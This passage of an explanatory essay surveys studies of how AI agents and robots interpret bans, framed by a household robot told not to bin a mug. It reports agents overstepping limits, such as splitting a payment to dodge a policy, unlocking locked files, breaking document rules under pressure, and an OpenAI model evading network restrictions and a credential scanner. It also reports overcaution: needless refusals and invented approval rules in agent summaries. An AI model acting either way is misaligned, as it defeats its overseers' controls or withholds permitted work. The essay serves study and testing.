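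Whether using the cloth breaks the ban depends on the reason for the ban. If someone wants to keep the cup clean, a fresh cloth may be fine. If the cup has to stay where it is, moving it with a cloth still breaks the ban. Nudging Ana's mug into the bin would also defeat the purpose of her order.

Software agents also find ways around rules. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent broke a payment policy by splitting a $2,000 transfer into two of $1,000. The model refused the request when it could only write text. So a model's answer to "would this be allowed?" is poor evidence of what it will do once it controls a payment system or a robot's arm.

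Users can close gaps of this kind by stating the wider ban. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested personal agents that had to cancel a subscription while the company offered a discount or a pause. The users meant "cancel" to exclude these offers, but the models read the instruction too narrowly to rule them out. When users had ruled out such offers in advance, the agents accepted none in 1,343 episodes across 17 models.

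### Misreading a ban or acting against it

The subscription result suggests that we can tell a misreading from a deliberate breach by spelling out the ban and seeing whether the behaviour stops. Lim and Neo (2026) did this with coding agents in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another language model continue it by playing the user and the computer. The agent had to change a file that turned out to be locked against editing.

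| Model | Tried to get round the lock, no stated rule | Tried to get round the lock, explicit rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 | 87 to 94 of 100 each | see below |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | | 0 of 100 |
| Kimi K3 | | 13 of 100 |

Without a stated rule, the agents mostly treated the lock as a fault to fix. Two of the three stopped completely once the project's instructions banned editing locked files, so they had probably misjudged what the lock meant. Kimi K3 is harder to classify because in one run it acknowledged the ban as a hard constraint and then looked for a way round it, while in another it began to unlock the file, reread the rule, and put the change in a different file.

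Lim and Neo found milder overreach when users only asked "how" or "why" and requested no change. Agents edited files in 6 to 31 of 100 such sessions. Some of those edits touched only comments or documentation, and a human checker didn't always count them as overreach. These agents treated a question as an order, much as a robot might take "Is that mug still in use?" as a request to clear it.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about agents that know a rule and break it. The researchers put 12 models whose weights anyone can download to work in simulated organisations. In each of 97 scenarios, the agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that lacked a second signature. Nobody was available to give approval, so the right course was to stop and report. In some runs, the researchers told the agent to finish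 the task and sent it back to work up to six times when it stopped.

| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure to finish | Violations with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| in the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| in an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents under pressure broke document rules, the rule had already appeared on their screen in 98.3% of cases. Lee and colleagues also had another language model examine a sample of violations. In 87 of the 98 that involved document rules, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The most common reason agents gave for overriding a rule was the user's goal.

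The sample included only tasks on which the same model had kept the rule when nobody pressed it to finish. In 88% of those earlier runs, the agent cited the rule or the missing approval as its reason for stopping. These agents had applied the rule correctly to the same case, so they probably hadn't misunderstood what it covered. The sample can't show why some models broke document rules in more than half of the tasks when there was no pressure.

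In some violations, the agent may have misjudged whether an exception applied. In 52 of the 178 violations in the full sample, the agent used an emergency option whose conditions the situation didn't meet. But one of these agents had noted, before using the option, that it was meant for a different case.

Individual models also varied widely around the averages. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. Lee and colleagues designed the tasks so that agents could not complete them honestly, so the figures don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

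The gap between the two rows of the table matters for Ana's robot. If Cem asks for a clear table and Ben has left a note saying "Please don't throw away my things", the note resembles a rule in a document. Developers have good reason to give such text less weight, since anybody can hide instructions in a web page or email. Anthropic's constitution accordingly tells Claude to treat instructions in documents as information, not as commands, but still to take them into account. A robot that learned not to treat them as commands, but didn't learn to take them into account, would follow Cem and ignore Ben. This is only a possible explanation of the gap, because Lee and colleagues didn't test Claude or any household robot.

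Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* that pressure to finish raised violations from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. The rate returned to roughly its earlier level when the user asked for the basis of each action before allowing the next, but not when the user stayed silent, agreed, or said they trusted the agent. People usually want a robot to clear the table while they do something else, which is the condition in which these agents behaved worst.

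Explicit bans seem to be less reliable when they contain exceptions. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examined agents whose memory still contained withdrawn permissions. Agents given an explicit ban still took the unsafe action in 12.9% of trials. Most of those cases came from the one ban with an exception, which prohibited deleting backups without written approval. Agents broke that ban in 46.1% of trials and the other four in 4.6% overall. The exception may not be the only cause, because the withdrawn permission in the backup scenario also claimed to take precedence over other rules. An agent that mistook the old permission for valid approval would have misread the situation rather than defied the ban. A robot told "Don't throw away Ana's things unless she agrees" could make the same mistake if its record of her consent were outdated.

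### Two incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's account of its long-running model includes two cases from internal use. In the first, a user told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions that kept it off the internet, then posted the results publicly on GitHub.

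"Only to Slack" leaves little doubt about scope, because "only" rules out everywhere else. The model may have misjudged which of two conflicting instructions took priority. That mistake could explain why it tried to post on GitHub, but not why it then got around a restriction meant to stop it.

In the second case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model disguised a credential so that the scanner would not recognise it, and stated this purpose both to the user and in its reasoning. Two cases can't show how common such behaviour is, especially since OpenAI chose which ones to publish.

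When a ban is only implied, as by a locked file or by "that's mine" without the "Don't", current agents often fail to recognise it or to see how far it reaches. When somebody has stated the ban and the agent has read it, most of the violations that researchers have examined closely are ones where the agent put its task ahead of the ban. How often this happens depends heavily on the model.

If the model misreads the order, a clearer order or a question to Ana can help. If it understands her and finishes the job anyway, neither will help, and the designer needs a check outside the model, such as a program that checks the stored rules before the arm moves.

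OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was not enough. It paused access to the model, then restored it with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When the company replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. A check on each movement of Ana's robot would likewise allow it to put her mug on a tray and later empty the tray into the bin, so the designer would also have to check what ends up in the bin.

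## Testing for rules that are too broad or too narrow

A test of a rule's scope has to measure what the robot does as well as what it wrote down. Liang and colleagues found that the breadth of their agents' notes didn't consistently predict how often the agents later acted unsafely. Some agents overstepped even when they had only a transcript of the earlier session, which contained the user's own words and no broader rule.

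### Building the test

For Ana's robot, a test could have four steps:

1. Write down the intended rule, including the actions, people, times and exceptions it covers. Suppose the household settles on "Don't throw away anyone's things without their consent."
2. Run every test case without Ana's order, to see what the robot does anyway.
3. Give the order, then change one thing at a time from the original case.
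4. For cases in which the robot should hold back, add similar ones in which it should go ahead.

The second step follows *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether software agents stay within set limits. It runs each task twice, changing only whether the agent is given a list of prohibitions or told that no restrictions apply. If Ana's robot leaves Ben's plate alone in both runs, her order didn't teach it to. *ScopeBench* also worded the prohibitions in two ways, as a casual message and as a formal brief, and found no significant difference in violations across the models as a group. That may not hold for Ana's order, because "Don't" and "Don't, that's mine" differ in content as well as style, so a tester should try both.

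*RefusalBench* (2025), which tests when language models decline to answer from documents, uses a precaution that would be useful in the third step. One of its two question sets was built by making controlled changes to questions that all the leading models under test had answered correctly. If a model fails on a changed question, the change is probably the cause. A tester could likewise start with objects that the robot already handles correctly.

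| What changes | Test case | What the robot should do | Mistakes it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| object | Ana's blue pen | leave it | "this mug", "mugs", "red things" |
| owner | an identical red mug of Ben's | leave it | "this mug", "Ana's things" |
| owner | an identical red mug that nobody owns | throw it away | "mugs", "red things", "anything" |
| action | carrying Ana's mug to a shelf | carry it | a ban on moving things |
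| time | Ana's mug the next day, while she is out | leave it | an order that lapses too soon |
| consent | Ana asks the robot to bin her mug | throw it away | a rule without exceptions |

The identical mugs aren't among the 20 objects, so the tester has to bring them. They serve the same purpose as the near-scope prompts in the *RLVF* experiments. Without the unowned mug, a robot that refuses to throw anything away would pass every test about owners. Testing one change at a time makes a mistake easier to trace, but it misses mistakes that appear only when changes are combined. The tester should therefore add a few mixed cases, such as Ben consenting to the disposal of Ana's mug.

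The user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also used cases that look alike. People supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the day's goals and seven went too far. Spending, sending and deleting each included both kinds, so a blanket ban on deletion would have blocked something the user needed. Every action that accessed private information went too far. A blanket ban on that access would have made no mistakes, so the study couldn't show whether a more precise rule does better there.

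### Scoring the same rule against two intentions

Suppose the robot has chosen one of the six candidate rules, and the tester compares it with the intended rule across all 20 objects. Precision falls when the robot's rule protects objects that the intended rule doesn't, and recall falls when it misses objects that the intended rule protects. The table gives both scores for two possible intended rules.

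| Learned rule | Precision if Ana meant "anyone's things" | Recall | Precision if Ana meant "Ana's things" | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| this mug | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| mugs | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| red things | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ana's things | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| anyone's things | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| anything | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Suppose one robot has learned to protect "Ana's things" and another has learned to protect "anyone's things". If the intended rule is "anyone's things", the first robot never protects an object needlessly but misses two thirds of those it should protect. If Ana meant only her own things, the first robot makes no errors and the second has a precision of 0.33. Each robot behaves the same way in both cases, so testers can't score either one until they have fixed the intended scope. If they fix it after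 seeing the results, they can make either robot look good.

The mix of objects also affects the scores. "Anything" has a precision of 0.75 under the first intention only because people own 15 of the 20 objects. If they owned five, its precision would be 0.25. A tester should therefore report how many test cases are really off limits, along with the scores of a robot that refuses everything and a robot that allows everything.

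Neither score reflects how serious a mistake is. With invented penalties of 20 for throwing away a forbidden object and 1 for leaving an object needlessly, learning "Ana's things" when the household meant "anyone's things" gives a total penalty of 200 over the whole table, while the opposite mistake gives 10. Questions should be counted separately, because a robot that asked about all 20 objects could otherwise get a perfect score.

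### What sixty clean trials prove

Suppose the robot faces an off-limits object in 60 independent trials and never throws one away. If its true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)<sup>60</sup>. For p = 0.05 this is about 0.046, so a robot that errs one time in 20 would still pass about one such test in 22. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out only error rates above about 4.9%.

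This upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of trials without a mistake, so bringing it down to 1% takes about 300 trials. The difference matters because the table holds 15 objects that belong to somebody. If the robot has a 5% chance of wrongly throwing away each one, it will throw away at least one in about 54% of clearings.

The trials must also be independent. Showing the robot the same mug 60 times in the same light is closer to one trial than to 60. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, shows how mistakes can cluster. She looked for made-up restrictions in the summaries that software agents write for themselves when they run out of room for earlier text. In the first stage, 61 of the 64 confirmed cases came from three of the 24 task templates. A tester who had left out those three would have found almost no cases, however many times she ran the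 others.

Testers also need a second set of trials, with objects nobody minds losing, to measure how often the robot leaves things it should clear. Sixty trials with off-limits objects can't measure this.

### A learner that found too many norms

Ninell Oldenburg and Tan, who also worked on the ownership robot, measured precision and recall in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Their learner joined a simulated world with apple orchards, a river and marked territories, where three experienced agents followed five norms. One norm banned stepping onto a square with apples in someone else's territory, and another required cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty.

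The learner watched for 300 steps and received no orders. It considered 68 possible norms and gave each a starting probability of 0.05. A norm counted as learned once its probability reached 0.95. The results are averages over 13 runs.

| Share of the episode completed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 75% | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.83 |

These scores count norms, not the cases that norms cover. By the end, the learner had found about four of the five real norms and had also accepted roughly nine that nobody followed. Watching for longer improved its recall but reduced its precision. The final scores also imply about nine false norms in runs with only one real norm, so the learner seems to have picked up false norms at about the same rate however many real ones there were.

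Oldenburg and Tan inspected the runs and give two main causes. The first is that agents sometimes avoided a situation by accident. Somebody always cleaned the river before it became more than 55% dirty, so nobody ever walked about while it was dirtier than that. The learner inferred that walking was forbidden above that level. Similarly, a robot that has never seen anyone throw away the fruit bowl might infer that the bowl is protected, even if nobody has had a reason to throw it away.

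The second cause is that the candidate norms overlapped and the learner judged each separately. "Don't move if the river is more than 30% dirty" covers every case in which the river is more than 40% dirty, so a learner that compared whole sets of norms would gain nothing by adding the 40% norm once it had accepted the 30% one. But 68 norms form far too many sets to compare, so Oldenburg and Tan's learner updated each norm's probability as if that norm were the only one. Evidence for one norm therefore also raised the probability of its near-duplicates. The calculation for Ana's order avoided this by requiring the probabilities of the six rules to add up to 1.

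The two kinds of false norm do different amounts of harm. If the household rule is "anyone's things" and the robot learns both that and "Ana's things", half its rules are false, but it still protects exactly the right 15 objects. A false ban on touching the fruit bowl, however, stops the robot from touching something it is allowed to touch. The paper doesn't report how many false norms were of each kind, so we can't work out from a precision of 0.32 how often the learner would have held back needlessly.

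The learner could also miss a norm because the agents often failed to follow it. Farmers were supposed to pay cleaners in apples but had to run after the cleaners to do so, and after 300 steps the learner gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4. A robot that learns by watching could conclude that the people in a house don't mind losing pens, when they do mind but are careless.

Ana's reprimand is better evidence than accidental avoidance, because somebody actually objected.

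### Keeping to the rule and defeating its purpose

A robot can learn exactly the rule it was given and still do what the speaker wanted to prevent. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital about an idea of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains how. Suppose a system ranks action X highest, and its designer adds a penalty P meant to rule out X. The next-best action may be X′, the action most similar to X that doesn't trigger P.

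Suppose the robot scores its options by how well they clear the table. These scores are invented:

| Action | Score | With a ban on throwing | With a ban on throwing and pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| throw Ana's mug into the bin | 10 | banned | banned |
| push it into the bin with a tray | 9 | chosen | banned |
| carry it to a shelf | 6 | | chosen |
| leave it | 0 | | |

Under the first ban, the robot loses one point and Ana still loses her mug. The second leads to a result she would accept, but only because the designer thought of pushing. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why near-copies are a common problem. The system was attempting the banned behaviour, so it probably had a high score, and very similar behaviour may score nearly as well.

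This is mainly a problem for systems that search for the highest-scoring action. A robot that puts an object down and moves on whenever someone says "don't" won't look for a way round the ban. But language models can also produce such plans, as when models in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* proposed pushing a cup with a cloth. For each forbidden action, a tester should therefore list other ways to reach the same result, starting with the most similar, and check whether the robot uses any of them. The designer can also ban the result instead of the action, so that the rule covers the tray without having to name it.

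### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers have argued for decades about gaps between a rule and its reason, mostly using an invented rule that bans vehicles from a park. The example comes from a 1958 debate between the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts that Hart thought a rule has a core of clear applications, such as cars in this case, and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones around it. Fuller answered with the counterexample of a military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial, and insisted that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself. *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) lists some of the cases that people have argued about since, which include ambulances, pushchairs and wheelchairs.

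Legal theorists call a rule over-inclusive if it covers cases its reason doesn't, and under-inclusive if it misses cases its reason does cover. If the park rule is meant to keep visitors safe, it is over-inclusive because it bans the memorial truck and under-inclusive because it allows a galloping horse. These faults differ from over-generalisation and under-generalisation, which are mistakes in learning. Even if a robot has learned the household's rule perfectly, the rule may fit its reason badly.

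Property provides many such cases. The first five rows of the table use the rule "Don't throw away anyone's things without their consent", and the last uses "Don't touch that."

| Case | What the wording requires | What the purpose suggests |
|---|---|---|
| a pencil stub that Ben abandoned weeks ago | leave it, if it still counts as his | throw it away |
| an umbrella that a guest forgot weeks ago | leave it | leave it |
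| a teapot that Ana and Ben share, when only Ana agrees to bin it | unclear | wait for Ben |
| Cem's tea towel, which has caught fire | don't dispose of it | put the fire out, even if the towel is lost |
| a library book that Ana borrowed | no protection, if "anyone" means residents | leave it |
| Ana's half-finished jigsaw, which the robot could push aside with a tray | allowed, if a tray doesn't count as touching | leave it |

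The pencil and the umbrella are useful to test together because the pencil is abandoned and the umbrella is only forgotten, but both have lain unused for weeks and a camera can't tell the difference. The pencil is a borderline case for the prohibition, since an object its owner has given up arguably belongs to nobody.

The library book example shows that a gap in a rule can be hard to spot in the program. In Tan and colleagues' rule code, "any" means any person the robot has a record of, so a robot with no record of the library would treat the book as unowned.

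The jigsaw row assumes that Ana is worried about losing her progress. As with the cup and the cloth, a different reason could make the tray acceptable, so the tester has to state the reason in the test case.

### Following the wording or the purpose

The best argument for following the wording is that it makes the robot predictable. Ana can tell what the robot will do with her pencil without knowing how it would reason about her attachment to pencils, and a tester can write down the right answers before the test starts. A robot that follows purposes can also find reasons to break a rule. When the agents that Lee and colleagues studied broke rules, they most often cited the user's goal, and a robot asked to clear a table always has such a goal to cite.

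According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, Schauer agrees with Hart that rules often have a core of plain meaning that people can apply without thinking about purposes or consequences. On this view, hard cases at the edge don't make the easy ones uncertain. The robot, for example, doesn't need a theory of property to leave Ana's photograph alone.

The case for following the purpose is that the wording sometimes leads to results nobody wants. A robot that lets the tea towel burn because it belongs to Cem has obeyed the rule but endangered the house. The wording also allows every workaround the speaker didn't think to mention, such as the tray. According to the same review, Schauer credits Fuller with capturing the sense in American law that judges may, in rare cases, depart from a law's plain meaning.

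A robot could use the order's purpose to add protection freely, but remove protection only when the owner agrees. It would spare the library book and the jigsaw on its own judgement, and ask Ben about his pencil stub. This fits the assumption that throwing away the wrong thing does far more harm than leaving something on the table. The designer needs to write an exception for emergencies beforehand, because the robot may have no time to ask while the towel burns.

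The drawback is that the robot will protect more than the stated rule requires, and people correct that kind of mistake less often. But the policy is easy to test, because each edge case has one right answer (act, leave or ask) and the tester can count how often the robot asks about things that nobody wants.

### Language models that refuse too much

Language models make a similar mistake when they are trained to refuse dangerous requests and end up refusing harmless ones too. For *XSTest*, an early test for this, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that use similar words to unsafe ones, such as how to kill weeds or where to buy a can of coke. They then made 200 unsafe questions for contrast through small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) to "kill a person".

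| Model in 2023 | Safe questions refused outright |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original built-in instructions | 38% |
| Llama 2 without them | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B with safety instructions | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% |

Mistral 7B did best on the safe questions, but without safety instructions it complied with even the most unsafe requests. Röttger and colleagues blame needless refusals on "lexical overfitting", in which models react too strongly to certain words. Ana's robot would make this mistake if it refused to throw her ball to the dog because the request contains "throw" and "Ana's".

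Current models have nearly solved XSTest. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six production models on several such collections in August 2026. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's 250 safe questions (one to seven questions). On *FalseReject*, a newer and harder collection of harmless requests, they refused 15.2% to 45.2%. A perfect score on XSTest therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped over-generalising.

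These figures count only refusals that the model itself wrote. Some providers also run a separate filter that stops a request before or while the model answers. Of the six models, only Claude Opus 5 had a substantial share of its requests blocked this way.

| Collection | Blocked by the filter | Refused by Claude Opus 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe questions | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| OR-Bench-Hard, harmless requests | 17.4% | 6.2% | 23.6% |
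| FalseReject, harmless requests | 13.0% | 15.7% | 28.7% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 34.6% | 59.7% | 94.3% |

A tester who looked only at the model would underestimate the product's needless refusals and think it handles harmful requests worse than it does. The same applies to a robot with a program that checks its rules before the arm moves. The tester should score the whole robot, then find out which part caused each mistake.

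Automatic scoring can also miscount refusals. A program that searched for typical refusal openings counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers as refusals, while two other models judging the answers counted 20.9%. The program's count was higher because GPT-5 mini often begins with a refusal and then answers. A robot might likewise say it won't touch Ana's mug and then pick it up.

### Tests that measure both errors

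*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both errors in 21 models whose weights anyone can download. The correlation between needless refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032, practically zero. The table shows five of the models on one of the four test collections.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
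| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata did badly on both harmful and harmless requests, and Qwen did well on both, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence that a model refuses the right things. But the correlation is across different models and doesn't show that a designer can make one model more cautious without making it refuse more harmless requests. Safety instructions did make Mistral 7B refuse more harmless requests. The figures for harmful answers are less certain than those for refusals, because the two models that judged the answers agreed closely on refusals but much less on harmful compliance. All 21 models tested are old or small by current standards.

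Models that take spoken requests seem to do worse. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which measures both errors in audio models, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Average refusal rates fell when the models also received a written description of the background. A household robot might similarly do better if it received a note of who is in the room and what they are doing along with the spoken order.

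All these refusals come from training on many examples, so they can't show how far a model extends a single prohibition. Chu's study is much closer to Ana's case. Each of her tasks had a *permission ledger*, a list of which actions were allowed, forbidden or subject to someone's approval, so she could count both invented restrictions and invented permissions in the agents' summaries.

| Model | Summaries with an invented restriction | Summaries with an invented permission |
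|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.4% | 1.3% |

These rates are probably too low, because two AI readers checked only the summaries that a simple program had flagged. When people reread a sample, they also found more unsupported claims than the AI readers had.

In one case, an agent's request to publish to "release notes for version 4.2" was rejected because that wasn't the name of the permitted destination. Its summary then recorded a broader rule, that publishing the release notes needed explicit approval, although the ledger allowed it without any. The agent that continued from this summary asked for confirmation in all four of its runs.

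Removing the false rule didn't reliably fix the problem. In the main test on new templates, after Chu replaced the invented restrictions with neutral text, agents still asked for confirmation in 119 of 148 runs, compared with 126 before. Telling the agents what they were allowed to do, including the right target, stopped most of these requests. A designer who finds that Ana's robot has learned "anything" should therefore probably delete the rule and also tell the robot which objects it may clear.

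Chu also replaced one sentence in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval", with one that explained where such requirements come from. Invented restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% of summaries on the original templates and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new ones. She also counted requests for approvals that the ledger did require. These hardly changed, which showed that the agents hadn't simply become less careful.
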